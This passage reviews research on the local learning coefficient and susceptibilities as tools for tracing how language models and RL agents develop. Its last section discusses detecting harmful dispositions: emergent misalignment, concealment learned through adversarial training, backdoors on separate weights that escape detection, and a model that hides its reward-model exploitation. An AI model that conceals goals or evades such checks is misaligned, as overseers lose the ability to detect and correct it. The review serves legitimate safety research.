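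The smallest shift makes one token slightly more common after one context. L′ is then the loss on that token alone, and χ is its per-token susceptibility. In a model with 16 attention heads, each token in context has 16 of these susceptibilities. Their average over a dataset should agree with the susceptibility to the whole dataset. When Baker and colleagues shifted 10% of the data, the average per-token values should have been 10 times the dataset values. The best-fitting ratio was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958.

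### Two heads and two patterns

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, with one weight each, and let a and b be the distances of these weights from their trained values. The data contain four equally common tokens. The losses on two repeated names, "Vasquez" and "Okafor", rise by 1.2a² and 0.8a². The losses on two word endings, "-tion" and "-ment", rise by 1.2b² and 0.8b². The average loss therefore rises by 0.5a² + 0.5b².

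To fill in head A's column, keep b at zero and draw a from a normal distribution with variance 1. For "Vasquez", the token's excess loss minus the average is 1.2a² − 0.5a² = 0.7a². Its covariance with φ = 0.5a² is 0.35 times the variance of a², which is 2, so the susceptibility is −0.7. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Token | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "Vasquez" | −0.7 | 0.5 |
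| Repeated "Okafor" | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ending "-tion" | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Ending "-ment" | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The rows show which tokens belong together, since the two names have one pattern of signs and the two endings have the other. The columns show that the heads respond in opposite ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds both facts at once. Its first component is head A minus head B, which accounts for 96% of the variation. Replacing every label in the table with a random number would not change the result. Baker and colleagues infer a network's organisation from the pattern of its responses in this way, and they call the approach structural inference.

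Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility to mean that a head helps to predict the token, and a positive one to mean that the head works against it. In the toy table, head A has no effect on word endings, yet its susceptibility is 0.5 for both of them, because the calculation compares each token with the average. A positive value may therefore just mean that the head matters less for this token than for most. Baker and colleagues also tested whether the sign matched the direct effect of a head's output on a token's probability, and found no simple relation.

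### Recovering a known circuit

Baker and colleagues tested structural inference on the two-layer, 16-head language model whose stages and circuits earlier studies had described. They took 20,000 tokens in context from each of several text collections, including code, patents, legal opinions and emails. They calculated per-token susceptibilities, rescaled each head's column to the same spread, and applied PCA to each layer separately.

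The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads in a layer responded in nearly the same way, with negative values for spaces and the starts of words, and positive values for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to divide the stream of tokens into words.

The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variation, but in both layers it separated the heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit (the previous-token, current-token and induction heads) from all the others. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a random division would rarely match in even one layer. The same separation appeared in all four training runs examined, although different heads formed the circuit in each. The third component was partly related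 to bracket matching, but the heads involved matched the known ones less clearly.

The first component may owe some of its size to the formula used, and so be weaker evidence about the model than it appears. In Baker and colleagues' formula, the averages that involve φ come from sampling runs in which only one head's weights vary. The token's average loss relative to the overall loss comes from a run in which every weight varies. A token whose loss rises unusually fast when the whole network is disturbed therefore gets a higher value for every head. Rescaling the columns then hides differences in the size of this effect. Some of the shared response could arise this way even if the heads had little in common. Taking both kinds of average from the same run would show how much of the first component remains.

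Two other checks support the method. For the heads and text collections the researchers compared, per-token susceptibilities barely correlated with the ordinary loss or with the rise in loss after removing a head, so they do not simply repeat either measure. PCA on the susceptibilities for whole text collections at 29 checkpoints again separated the second layer's multigram heads from its induction heads. Neither check shows that the sampler settings are right, and Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality their main limitation.

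This study used human labels only after the PCA. To interpret each component, the researchers looked at its most extreme tokens and counted how many fitted six patterns they had defined by hand. One was the induction pattern, a repeated pair of tokens in which the second follows the first less than about 5% of the time in ordinary text. They could recognise the induction circuit because earlier work had identified its heads. In an unfamiliar model, the same calculation would produce a group of heads and a list of tokens, and someone would still have to work out what they had in common.

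### Maps of a model's development

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these groups through training in the same model. They calculated 16 susceptibilities for each of 260,000 tokens from 13 text collections. They then used a program called UMAP to plot the tokens on a low-dimensional map, keeping each one close to its nearest neighbours in the original data. They repeated this at four checkpoints, from step 900 to the end of training.

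UMAP received no information about token types. The researchers coloured the finished maps using eight hand-defined patterns, such as numbers, brackets and word endings. At step 900 the colours were mixed, but by the end of training the map was a long, thin body with stripes of different colours, so tokens of the same type had come to have similar susceptibilities.

Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body became thicker as repeated sequences moved to one side and word endings to the other. This period roughly matches the fourth stage in the LLC curve, when the induction circuit forms. But the average susceptibilities for repeated sequences had begun to change slowly at about step 2,000, well before the LLC curve had a separate stage for the circuit.

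The other change was the growth of a "spacing fin", a thin sheet of space characters and similar tokens that extends from the body. It contains spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code, and the number of preceding spaces tends to increase towards the outer edge. Nobody had previously described this structure in the model, so it is better evidence of discovery than the induction circuit is. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, probably using many heads, but they have not found the mechanism. A longer run of spaces may also make another space easier to predict, which could change the susceptibilities even if the model does not count them.

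The maps for all four training runs had similar shapes, stripes and a spacing fin, but the fin developed differently. In two runs, a group of spacing tokens separated from the body and later rejoined it, but not in the other two. The fin may also depend on the model's small vocabulary, which often represents a space as a separate token instead of joining it to the next word.

### What the maps can distort

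A map with two or three dimensions cannot preserve all the distances between points that have 16 coordinates. UMAP gives priority to near neighbours, so the distance between two far-apart regions of the map may mean little. It also tends to spread points evenly, even where the density of the original data varies. If UMAP is set to use too few neighbours, it can split a continuous group into false clusters.

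Wang and colleagues used 45 neighbours for the published UMAP maps, but also tried values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every value. This guards against features that depend on one setting, but not against distortions that UMAP produces at all settings.

A check that does not use UMAP also supports the thickening of the body. Among tokens in repeated sequences, the share of variation along the second principal component rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. The evidence for the spacing fin is more mixed. A plot of the first three principal components did not show the fin, and its tokens lay in a dense cluster with other spacing tokens. Wang and colleagues infer that later components contain the information that separates them. However, the original susceptibilities did change with the number of preceding spaces, so the difference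 between these tokens is real even if the fin's shape on the map is partly an artefact. The researchers relied on maps to show that spacing tokens separated from the body and later returned, although the separation persisted when they increased the number of neighbours to 125.

### Clusters found in the original numbers

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters in the susceptibilities themselves and used UMAP only for illustration. They studied a larger model, Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 text collections. They first subtracted each token's average susceptibility across the heads to remove the shared response that dominated the smaller model. They then built a network by linking each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities.

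A good cluster in such a network has many links inside it and few that lead out. Conductance measures this as the share of the group's link ends that belong to links leading outside. If the tokens in a group have 1,000 link ends and 100 of them belong to such links, the conductance is 0.1. The program starts from one token and uses PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages, to list the tokens most closely connected to it. It cuts the list where the conductance is lowest and accepts the group if this value is low enough. It then removes those tokens and starts again from another token.

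The program found 510 clusters, which reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. Some contained a single token in one kind of context. For example, "00" was in one cluster when it was part of a time, such as 12:00, and in another when it was part of a hexadecimal number. Asterisks used for multiplication were in a different cluster from those used for italics. Other clusters grouped different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or letters used as variables after a multiplication sign.

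No step so far used a description of any cluster. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, then wrote the descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, they judged that most had a single theme covering more than 90% of the examples. This is encouraging, but people can often find a theme for a group after seeing its members. A stronger test would be to give someone only the description and ask them to predict which new tokens belong to the cluster.

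### Why similar tokens might cluster

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory of patterns in text, which they call modes. The theory uses a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token. Each entry is the probability of that token in that context. Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, splits this table into simpler patterns, the modes. For example, if every sentence is followed by either a capitalised word or a new line, one mode describes the average mixture of the two outcomes, and another describes how strongly a particular context favours one over the other.

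Under this theory, a token's list of susceptibilities is a sum over pairs of modes, minus a constant. Each term is the product of how far the pair accounts for the token in its context and how strongly the model responds to the pair. The first factor depends only on the data, while the second depends on the model. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Two different kinds of token may also fall into the same group because the model has not learned what distinguishes them.

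The researchers compare a cluster to a spectral line, a frequency at which a material absorbs or emits light strongly. The comparison depends on a step they cannot check directly, because calculating the modes to compare with the clusters would require the full table of probabilities for real text, which nobody knows.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders and larger models

Sparse autoencoders divide a model's internal activity into features without using susceptibilities, so they provide an outside comparison for the clusters. Gordon and colleagues counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens but not on those of other, randomly chosen clusters. By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters (51%) matched at least one feature.

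The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often arbitrary groups of similar tokens would match. A feature that merely detects opening brackets could match a cluster of them without reflecting their particular use. The features also came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Moreover, an autoencoder describes the model's activity after it has read a token, whereas a susceptibility describes how the model's components affect the prediction of that token. Perfect agreement would be unlikely anyway, because each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features.

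The match still matters because the three susceptibility studies of language models are not independent of one another. Baker, George Wang and Daniel Murfet co-authored all three.

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the groups of tokens stay clustered in larger models. They kept the same groups but calculated new susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The groups' conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups. The clusters therefore reflect something the models share, possibly patterns they all learned from the training data.

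Searches for new clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, although these models have presumably learned more patterns than Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances become less informative when more numbers describe each token. Cost is a smaller obstacle at this scale. Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to calculate susceptibilities for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at a single checkpoint.

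### Machines whose structure is known

Researchers can compare a group in a language model only with what other methods suggest. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) instead studied simple machines whose workings they could read directly. They examined 38,019 deterministic finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and then accept or reject it. The correct rule was to accept any string containing an A or a 0. All the automata gave the same answers on a set of test strings, so no test based only on those answers could tell them apart.

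But the machines worked in different ways. In some, accepted and rejected strings passed through separate intermediate states, while in others both used the same ones. To calculate susceptibilities, Snikkers and colleagues allowed a small chance of misreading each instruction, which turned a list of separate machines into a continuous landscape like that of a neural network.

Snikkers and colleagues then arranged the susceptibilities in a table with a row for each string and a column for each instruction. If a machine keeps the two paths separate, an accepted string never uses the instructions for the rejecting path. They prove that the block of the table for those strings and instructions then has rank at most 2, meaning that every row in it is a combination of at most two basic rows. The same is true of rejected strings and the instructions for the accepting path. Their numerical estimates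 agreed with the theorem. Among these machines the converse also held, so the ranks identified exactly which ones kept the paths separate.

The table of susceptibilities also reflects symmetry. Swapping A with 0, B with 1 and, where necessary, the two intermediate states leaves some machines working the same way. Their tables stay the same after the matching swap of rows and columns. For the other machines, the swap gives a different machine, and the two appear in mirror-image positions in plots of certain principal components.

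These results show that susceptibilities can distinguish machines that reach the same answers by different methods. A UMAP plot also separated machines with separate paths from the rest, but the ranks and the theorem do not depend on that plot. The machines are much simpler than a language model, and the researchers knew which properties to look for. The study supports the principle but does not show how often unfamiliar structure in a trained network would form recognisable groups.

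### When the researcher chooses the push

Susceptibilities can also answer a specific question if the researcher gives up the label-free approach. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) chose a physical property in advance, rather than looking for clusters, and tested how their models responded when that property became slightly more common.

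In their first experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids in which each square was either full or empty. Every training grid contained a connected path of full squares from bottom to top, a property called percolation, but the density of full squares varied. Most squares do not affect whether such a path exists, so the researchers isolated the contribution of critical squares, which must be full for the path to be completed, given the squares the model has already seen.

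This contribution was larger at lower densities throughout training, which suggested that sparse grids would make percolation easier to learn. The researchers tested this prediction by training new models on different mixtures of densities. Models trained on a higher proportion of sparse grids learned to produce connected paths faster than those trained on more dense grids. The unrestricted susceptibility did not reveal the difference, because it mainly reflected how well the model fitted the full range of densities. The ordinary loss and the size of its gradient also pointed to the result less clearly.

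In the second experiment, a transformer predicted the movement of colliding particles in a box. The data had no natural setting to adjust, so the researchers made states with larger total collision forces count more. When only the attention heads' weights varied, this shift raised the average loss early in training and lowered it later. This reversal coincided with a rapid fall in the error on colliding particles, but it did not appear when all the model's weights varied. Finding the signal therefore depended on choosing both the right property and the right part of the network.

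Influence functions, an older statistical tool, estimate how giving slightly more weight to one training example would change the loss on another example. Baker and colleagues show that a Bayesian form of influence is a special case of susceptibility, in which the covariance is between the losses on the two examples. Hitchcock and colleagues list the 2025 paper *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* among the works that use this approach to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

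Stagewise data attribution measures these influences at different points in training. To see why they might change, suppose one weight w determines the losses on two examples, (w−1)² and (w+1)². At w = −3, raising w lowers both losses, so learning from either example also helps with the other. When w reaches 0, raising it lowers the first loss but increases the second, so learning from either example now raises the loss on the other. A researcher who measured influence only at the end of training would see this conflict but miss the earlier period when each example helped the model learn the other.

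## Can it show when a disposition forms?

No published study appears to have used the LLC or susceptibilities to detect a harmful disposition as it formed. The closest results come from an agent in a small maze, a bracket-checking task and a reward model. There, the measurements reflected tendencies that affect a model's behavior, but the researchers already knew which tendencies to look for.

### Why dispositions are harder to detect than capabilities

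A capability is something a model can do, such as continue a repeated sequence. The loss usually falls when a model forms a capability that helps with the training task. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and it may have no effect on the loss. Suppose two customer-service models give the same correct answers to every question in their training data, but one would lie to a customer if it could tell that nobody would check. If that situation never comes up in training, the two models have the same loss.

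Other dispositions do lower the loss, but the loss doesn't show what kind the model has acquired. For example, people comparing two chatbot answers choose the longer one somewhat more often. A model that learns to predict their choices can lower its loss by judging quality better or just by favouring length.

### The hope of early detection

The founders of developmental interpretability hoped to catch dangerous changes during training, before a model could act on them. A signal from the weights would also make safety work less dependent on what models write. Levine notes that current practice relies heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the text a model produces while it reasons, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

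These signals can show when a harmful tendency forms only if it forms fairly suddenly. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Small transformers learn in stages, but Ji and colleagues found that Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and only partially.

The change must also affect the loss landscape on the data researchers use to measure it. Timaeus found boundaries in the LLC curve that did not appear in the loss curve, which is encouraging. However, those boundaries involve mechanisms the model used on its training data, and a harmful tendency might not be active on that data.

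Researchers must then distinguish the harmful change from the harmless ones. This is the weakest part of the argument because, as Ji and colleagues write, geometric measurements "cannot by themselves say which computation a change in geometry reflects". A long training run could produce many alarms, each needing a separate investigation.

Finally, the alarm has to come in time. This is less strict than requiring a forecast, because a team that detects a change soon after it happens can still stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

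### Extending the theory to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Developers use it to train AI agents, so it is a natural place to look for goals forming. Watanabe's theorem is about predicting data, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning.

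They replace the loss with regret, the highest average reward any policy can earn minus the current policy's average reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Their idealised learner weights parameter settings as a Bayesian learner does, but uses regret estimated from n recorded episodes instead of the loss.

The recorded episodes usually come from earlier versions of the agent, which would have acted differently, so the estimate weights each episode to correct for this. If a candidate policy would produce an episode with probability 0.3 and the policy that produced it had a probability of 0.1 of doing so, the episode counts three times.

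The theorem says that the free energy formula keeps its form around a suitable minimum:

F ≈ n · regret + λ log n

where λ is the LLC of the regret function. A Bayesian learner should therefore move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret as the number of episodes grows.

The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average reward from its starting position. This holds if every action has a deterministic outcome and the network can express an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are random. For example, if a safe action always earns 0.6 and a risky one earns 1 or 0 with equal chance, the best average is 0.6, but an episode can earn 1. The theorem also needs an extra condition at minima that are not global, and that condition must be checked case by case. The early stages of training involve such minima, so the proof applies less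 securely to those stages than to the optimal policy.

### A mouse that goes to the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The reward for reaching the cheese shrank with every step the mouse took. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The researchers trained 25 networks from different random starting points and estimated the LLC at several checkpoints in each stage:

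| Stage | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply between the stages while the estimated LLC rose, the same "opposing staircases" pattern that Chen and colleagues found in the polygon networks.

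The researchers identified the stages by comparing the mouse's policy with descriptions they had written. The experiment therefore shows that the LLC agrees with known stages, but doesn't show that it can discover unknown ones. They also chose settings that maximized the number of runs with both transitions. At some other settings, the mouse skipped the corner-seeking stage.

During the last stage, the LLC gradually fell in every run even though the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The researchers think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. An alarm based on the LLC could therefore go off with little change in what the agent does.

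The second stage resembles a misplaced goal, since the mouse went to the corner instead of looking for the cheese. But the cheese was often elsewhere, so the mouse earned less reward this way, and the regret curve also showed when the habit ended. The case is harder when the cheese is always in the corner during training, because going to the corner and going to the cheese then earn the same reward. Earlier work cited by Elliott and colleagues found that a mouse trained this way keeps going to the corner after the cheese has moved.

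### How limited training can favour a less aligned policy

Elliott and colleagues use the theorem to argue that stopping training early can leave an agent with the wrong policy for a systematic reason. Suppose the optimal policy is safe and a simpler policy has higher regret. A Bayesian learner favours the simpler one as long as

difference in λ > (n / log n) · difference in regret

The average LLC estimates for the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice differ by about 203. If these estimates were exact and the corner-seeking policy's regret were 0.1 higher, a Bayesian learner would favour that policy for roughly the first 20,000 episodes. If its regret were only 0.01 higher, the learner would favour it for about 250,000 episodes. A tendency that rarely reduces the agent's reward therefore takes much more training to remove.

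The paper suggests that the same reasoning could explain several problems that worry safety researchers. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that rule is simpler than judging quality. An agent trained in many environments might learn to gather resources everywhere because one general habit is simpler than a separate plan for each environment. These are hypotheses, since the experiments covered only the mouse.

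The argument also depends on an unproven analogy between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, and the harmful policy may not be the simpler one. The argument assumes that the policy with the lowest regret is safe, but if the reward itself encourages harm, more training makes the problem worse.

### Two rules with the same loss

The bracket task is a cleaner example of a disposition, because the training loss is the same whichever of two rules the model learns. A transformer is trained to classify whether a sequence of brackets, such as "(())", is correctly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. The two rules give different answers only on the excluded sequences, which a model that counts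 will wrongly accept.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which rule a model learns. Patterning uses susceptibilities in reverse. Researchers choose the change they want in a measurement near the trained weights, then calculate the smallest change in the training data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet tried to raise the unwanted rule's LLC relative to the other rule's, because a Bayesian learner favors the rule with the lower LLC when the losses are equal.

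Under some simplifying conditions, the calculation is a subtraction. Suppose that giving a sequence more weight raises the nesting rule's LLC by 0.3 and the counting rule's by 0.1. The researchers would increase the sequence's weight in proportion to the difference, 0.2, to promote counting, or reduce it by the same amount to promote nesting.

These effects were estimated by comparing the three models that did best on the excluded sequences with the three that did worst. Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets. "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind and usually close more brackets than they have opened. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them to the training data gives no evidence about which rule is right.

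Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new models on each version of the data. With the original data, the average accuracy on the excluded sequences, which no model saw during training, was 31%. Extra almost-nested sequences reduced it to 0.4%, so nearly every model learned to count. Extra almost-equal sequences raised it to 49.7%.

The LLC measurements only partly support the explanation. Adding almost-nested sequences raised the LLC of models that checked nesting and hardly affected those that counted, as predicted. Adding almost-equal sequences was also predicted to raise the LLC of the counting models, but it lowered the LLC of all the models, especially those that checked nesting. This still favoured the nesting rule, but not in the way the researchers had intended.

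The changes to the data were also large. Almost-nested sequences make up about 0.5% of random sequences, but the researchers replaced more than a third of the incorrect examples with them. This could influence training in ways unrelated to the LLC.

Wang and Murfet also used this approach on the induction circuit in the two-layer language model. When they gave no weight to the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they multiplied the weight of these tokens by four, the heads formed earlier, and often three formed instead of the usual one or two. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

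These experiments are good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about how a model will generalise, but weaker evidence for early detection. This is because the researchers needed the excluded sequences to sort the bracket models, and they compared finished models instead of looking for when each model's rule formed. Wang and Murfet describe the possible uses in alignment as "prospective".

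### Correcting a reward model

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use these scores to train the chatbot. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If it scores the better answer 2 points higher, it assigns that answer an 88% probability of being preferred. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers with lists and headings, whatever their quality.

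In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to this bias in a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B (9 billion parameters). They measured the bias with the RM-Bench benchmark. On its Easy questions, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the worse one. On its Hard questions, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and on its Normal questions, both answers have the same style. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

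They estimated how the loss on each kind of question would respond to each of 74,508 training pairs. They then calculated a weight for every pair that should raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on Hard ones, and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the better and worse answers. In a second version, they set separate targets for five types of question, such as chat and mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy of five models in each case:

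| Benchmark | Original training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The gains on Hard questions came with an almost equal loss on Easy ones, so the change mainly removed a preference for style rather than improving the model's judgment. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features without retraining, achieved a similar gain of 13.2 points on Hard questions in a different reward model.

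The three-target version also had a serious side effect on questions that test whether the model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on the Easy questions and rose from 75% to 89% on the Hard ones. The bias had reversed on these questions, so the model now did much better when the right answer was the shorter or plainer one.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this problem to 2,112 training pairs in which the better answer was at least twice as long as a short refusal. The calculation had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the loss of accuracy on the Easy questions fell from 44 points to 13. Setting separate targets for each type of question also avoided most of the damage.

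The weights also improved other models' accuracy on Hard questions, without any new susceptibility calculations. Accuracy rose by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. These gains make it easier to justify using about 2,000 hours of B200 processor time.

The results have no fully independent test. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The changes were also too large for the method's linear approximation to be reliable. Still, the study shows that susceptibilities can connect a known tendency in a fairly large model to particular training examples. It does not address when that tendency formed, and someone first had to discover the bias and build a benchmark for it.

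### Emergent misalignment and concealment

The clearest reported case of a harmful disposition forming suddenly is from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) found that models of several families and sizes learned the directions responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. They fine-tuned the models by adding a very small set of new weights, and saw the transition both in these weights and in misaligned behaviour.

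This supports the premise that a harmful tendency can form abruptly. But the evidence, as described there, came from the direction of the new weights and from behaviour, not from degeneracy. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also proposes that the gradient's size should peak before the behaviour changes. That would give a label-free warning that needs little compute, but the peak is so far only a prediction.

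Researchers have also used labels to find when a form of concealment appears in training. The forum post *When are concealment features learned* examined a model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. The author had found 43 sparse autoencoder features that distinguish answers that conceal the model's behaviour from answers that confess it. The features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after adversarial training, in which the model faced attempts to expose it. Teaching the model to exploit its reward was not enough to produce them. This narrows the change down to a phase of training, but only because the author already had examples of concealment to look for.

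### Tendencies that the data never trigger

A tendency may not affect the LLC if it appears only on inputs missing from the measured data. Suppose a model's output is w·x + t·z, where z is 1 if the input contains a secret phrase and 0 otherwise. On data without the phrase, t has no effect on the output, so the LLC is 1/2 whether t is 0 or 100, although the model would respond to the phrase very differently at those two values.

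Researchers can respond by measuring the LLC on other data. Elliott and colleagues point out that using one fixed regret function lets them compare agents trained under different conditions. But researchers have to know or guess which inputs matter.

Even the right inputs might not help. If researchers add the secret phrase to the data and compare each altered model with the checkpoint's own outputs, the weight t contributes 1/2 to the LLC at every value of t, harmless or not. Researchers would learn more, and more quickly, by reading the model's answer to the phrase.

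The bracket task provides better evidence. Its two rules differ only on the excluded sequences, yet models that had learned different rules also had different susceptibilities on ordinary training data. A tendency that shares weights with everyday behaviour may therefore be detectable without the inputs that trigger it, though a backdoor that uses separate weights could go undetected.

### Large effects with little change in geometry

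The LLC may also stay the same when a tendency becomes much stronger. Suppose a model's output follows a normal distribution with mean sθ and variance 1, where θ is a weight and s is a fixed strength. The excess loss is ½s²(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the trained value, so λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s. If s rises from 0.1 to 100, the same change in θ has a thousand times the effect on the output, but λ is still 1/2. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition, λ is half the number of independent ways in which a component's weights can affect the predictions, however large those effects are.

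Practical estimates are more sensitive to size because directions with very low curvature contribute little to them. They therefore change when a weak effect becomes moderate, but barely change when a moderate effect becomes strong.

Ji and colleagues found both behaviours in Pythia-1B. The trace of a component's Fisher matrix grows with the size of an effect. Changes in the trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in how much the model depended on that component (median rank correlation 0.51), but much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. An estimate that mainly counted constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it missed the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

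A tendency that depends on only a few weights would also be lost in the noise of LLC estimates. One direction in weight space can add at most 1/2 to the LLC, and repeated estimates varied by much more than that even for Hoogland and colleagues' small regression transformer. Refined LLCs help if researchers know which weights to measure. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, they could measure only the small set of weights that fine-tuning added.

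### Gradual change

A disposition that develops slowly might never produce a plateau in the LLC curve, and without plateaus the curve has no stage boundaries. This is a serious possibility for large models, which Hoogland and colleagues expect to develop more gradually.

Researchers can also work without boundaries by comparing the size of the LLC at two checkpoints, or by comparing a run with a similar one that used different data. Ji and colleagues did something like this when they correlated changes between neighbouring checkpoints of a model that was learning its bracket skill gradually. But without a distinct event, researchers need some other reason to look at a particular component or period.

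Slow change does leave time for ordinary behavioural tests, but they may not reveal a tendency that the model conceals.

### Has anyone detected a hidden goal this way?

In early 2025, Timaeus described projects to predict how vulnerable models are to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), malicious fine-tuning and backdoors. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The reward-model study is the closest published result to that aim, but it corrects a bias that was already known. No published work appears to have used the LLC or susceptibilities to reveal deception, a backdoor or a hidden goal.

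It is unclear whether any frontier laboratory monitors its training runs this way. The studies of the mouse, the bracket rules, the reward model and Pythia-1B came from university researchers and two groups, Timaeus and Resolution, so they provide little evidence about what companies do internally.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) provides a suitable test case. It releases a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so, along with the training data. The model reproduces one that four teams of human investigators had earlier tried to expose, and is meant for evaluating auditing methods. Researchers could use the data to train one model with the hidden objective and another on similar data without that objective. Someone who doesn't know which run is which could then use the LLC curves and susceptibilities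 from both to try to identify the model with the hidden objective and say when it acquired it.
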